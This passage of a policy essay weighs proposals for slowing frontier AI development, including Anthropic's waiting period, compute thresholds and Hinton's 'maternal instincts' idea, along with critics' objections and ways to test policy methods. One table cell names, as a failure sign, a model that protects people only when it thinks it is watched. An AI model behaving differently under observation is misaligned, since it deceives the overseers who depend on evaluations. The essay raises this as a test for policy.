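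Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. By contrast, he estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. He wants a much longer slowdown with an international agreement. The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) likens Anthropic's offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

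David Sacks called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, while businesses that build many small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). His argument is reasonable for audits and embedded evaluators, which cost roughly the same however much a company earns. But according to Parekh's summary, the plan covers only companies at or near the frontier, so most of the small models Sacks mentions would be exempt. The objection is stronger for a firm trying to catch up with the leaders.

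The charge fits the waiting period least well, because a wait probably hurts the company with the best model most and gives its competitors time to catch up. Amodei also rejects two protections that a company seeking favourable rules might want. He would let states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm even if they followed the rules, according to passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic could still benefit from the proposal. Amodei writes that its reputation for responsible practices helps it recruit, and the company had sold its first public shares less than two weeks earlier.

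As an alternative, Sacks argued in September that product liability should discipline AI companies, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). His proposal also needs testing. The AI Futures Project's scenario suggests that product liability would be weakest during a close race with China.

### Three proposals, four questions

Officials without time for any of the longer methods could ask how a proposal is meant to work, what evidence supports it, what would show that it had failed, and who gains from it. The table applies these questions to three proposals as an illustration. A proper assessment would need specialists to check each answer.

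| | "Maternal instincts" | Compute threshold | Waiting period of 60 to 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | AI would care about people, but nobody has a method for making it do so | Models above a set amount of training computation get closer checks | Safety work gets time to catch up before a new model speeds up research |
| Evidence | An analogy and a small simulation | Computation roughly predicts ability, but little supports any exact number | One forecasting model; a 14-day trial has just begun |
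| Sign of failure | A model protects people only when it thinks somebody is watching | A model below the threshold causes serious harm, or too many models exceed it for regulators to examine | Abilities improve just as fast, or companies divide upgrades into steps too small to count |
| Who gains | Researchers seeking grants; companies that can praise the idea without changing anything | Exempt universities and small firms | The leading company's competitors; developers who want a reputation for caution |

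The three proposals differ most clearly on the question about failure. Hinton set no test for maternal instincts, so for now no result could count against the idea. It may deserve research money, but a legislator has nothing to put into law. Regulators can observe both signs of failure for a compute threshold, so a threshold suits a reporting duty with a scheduled review.

The waiting period is specific enough to try, but Anthropic's trial will reveal little about whether it works. By METR's latest estimate, time horizons double every 3.6 months, so they grow by only about 9% in 14 days, and a pause in that growth would be hard to detect. The trial could show whether a company can keep a new model out of its research, and whether staff can agree on which research counts as safety work. A law would have to define "significantly greater capabilities", or companies could avoid the wait by upgrading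 their models gradually.

### Whether these methods improve policy

There is little evidence that any method of testing a proposal in advance leads to better policy. Narayanan's team applied its questions to five proposals but did not test whether officials who used the questions made better choices. The AI Futures Project's best example is a correction to its own plan. Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, writes in the foreword to *AI Scenarios 2030* that departments have used the earlier scenarios to stress-test policies, but she does not name a policy that changed as a result. The benchmark studies can expose a weak claim about a safety method, but they did not track what regulators did with the results.

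Pilots have a stronger record in other fields, for example in Mexico, but American cities made little use of the results of their own trials of letters and emails.

Researchers could test the other methods fairly cheaply. Specialists would plant serious faults in some of a set of AI proposals. Researchers would then randomly split officials into two groups, teach one group to use scenario scrutiny or the CSET questions, and give both groups the full set to review. If the trained group found no more of the faults than the other, governments would have little reason to adopt the method.
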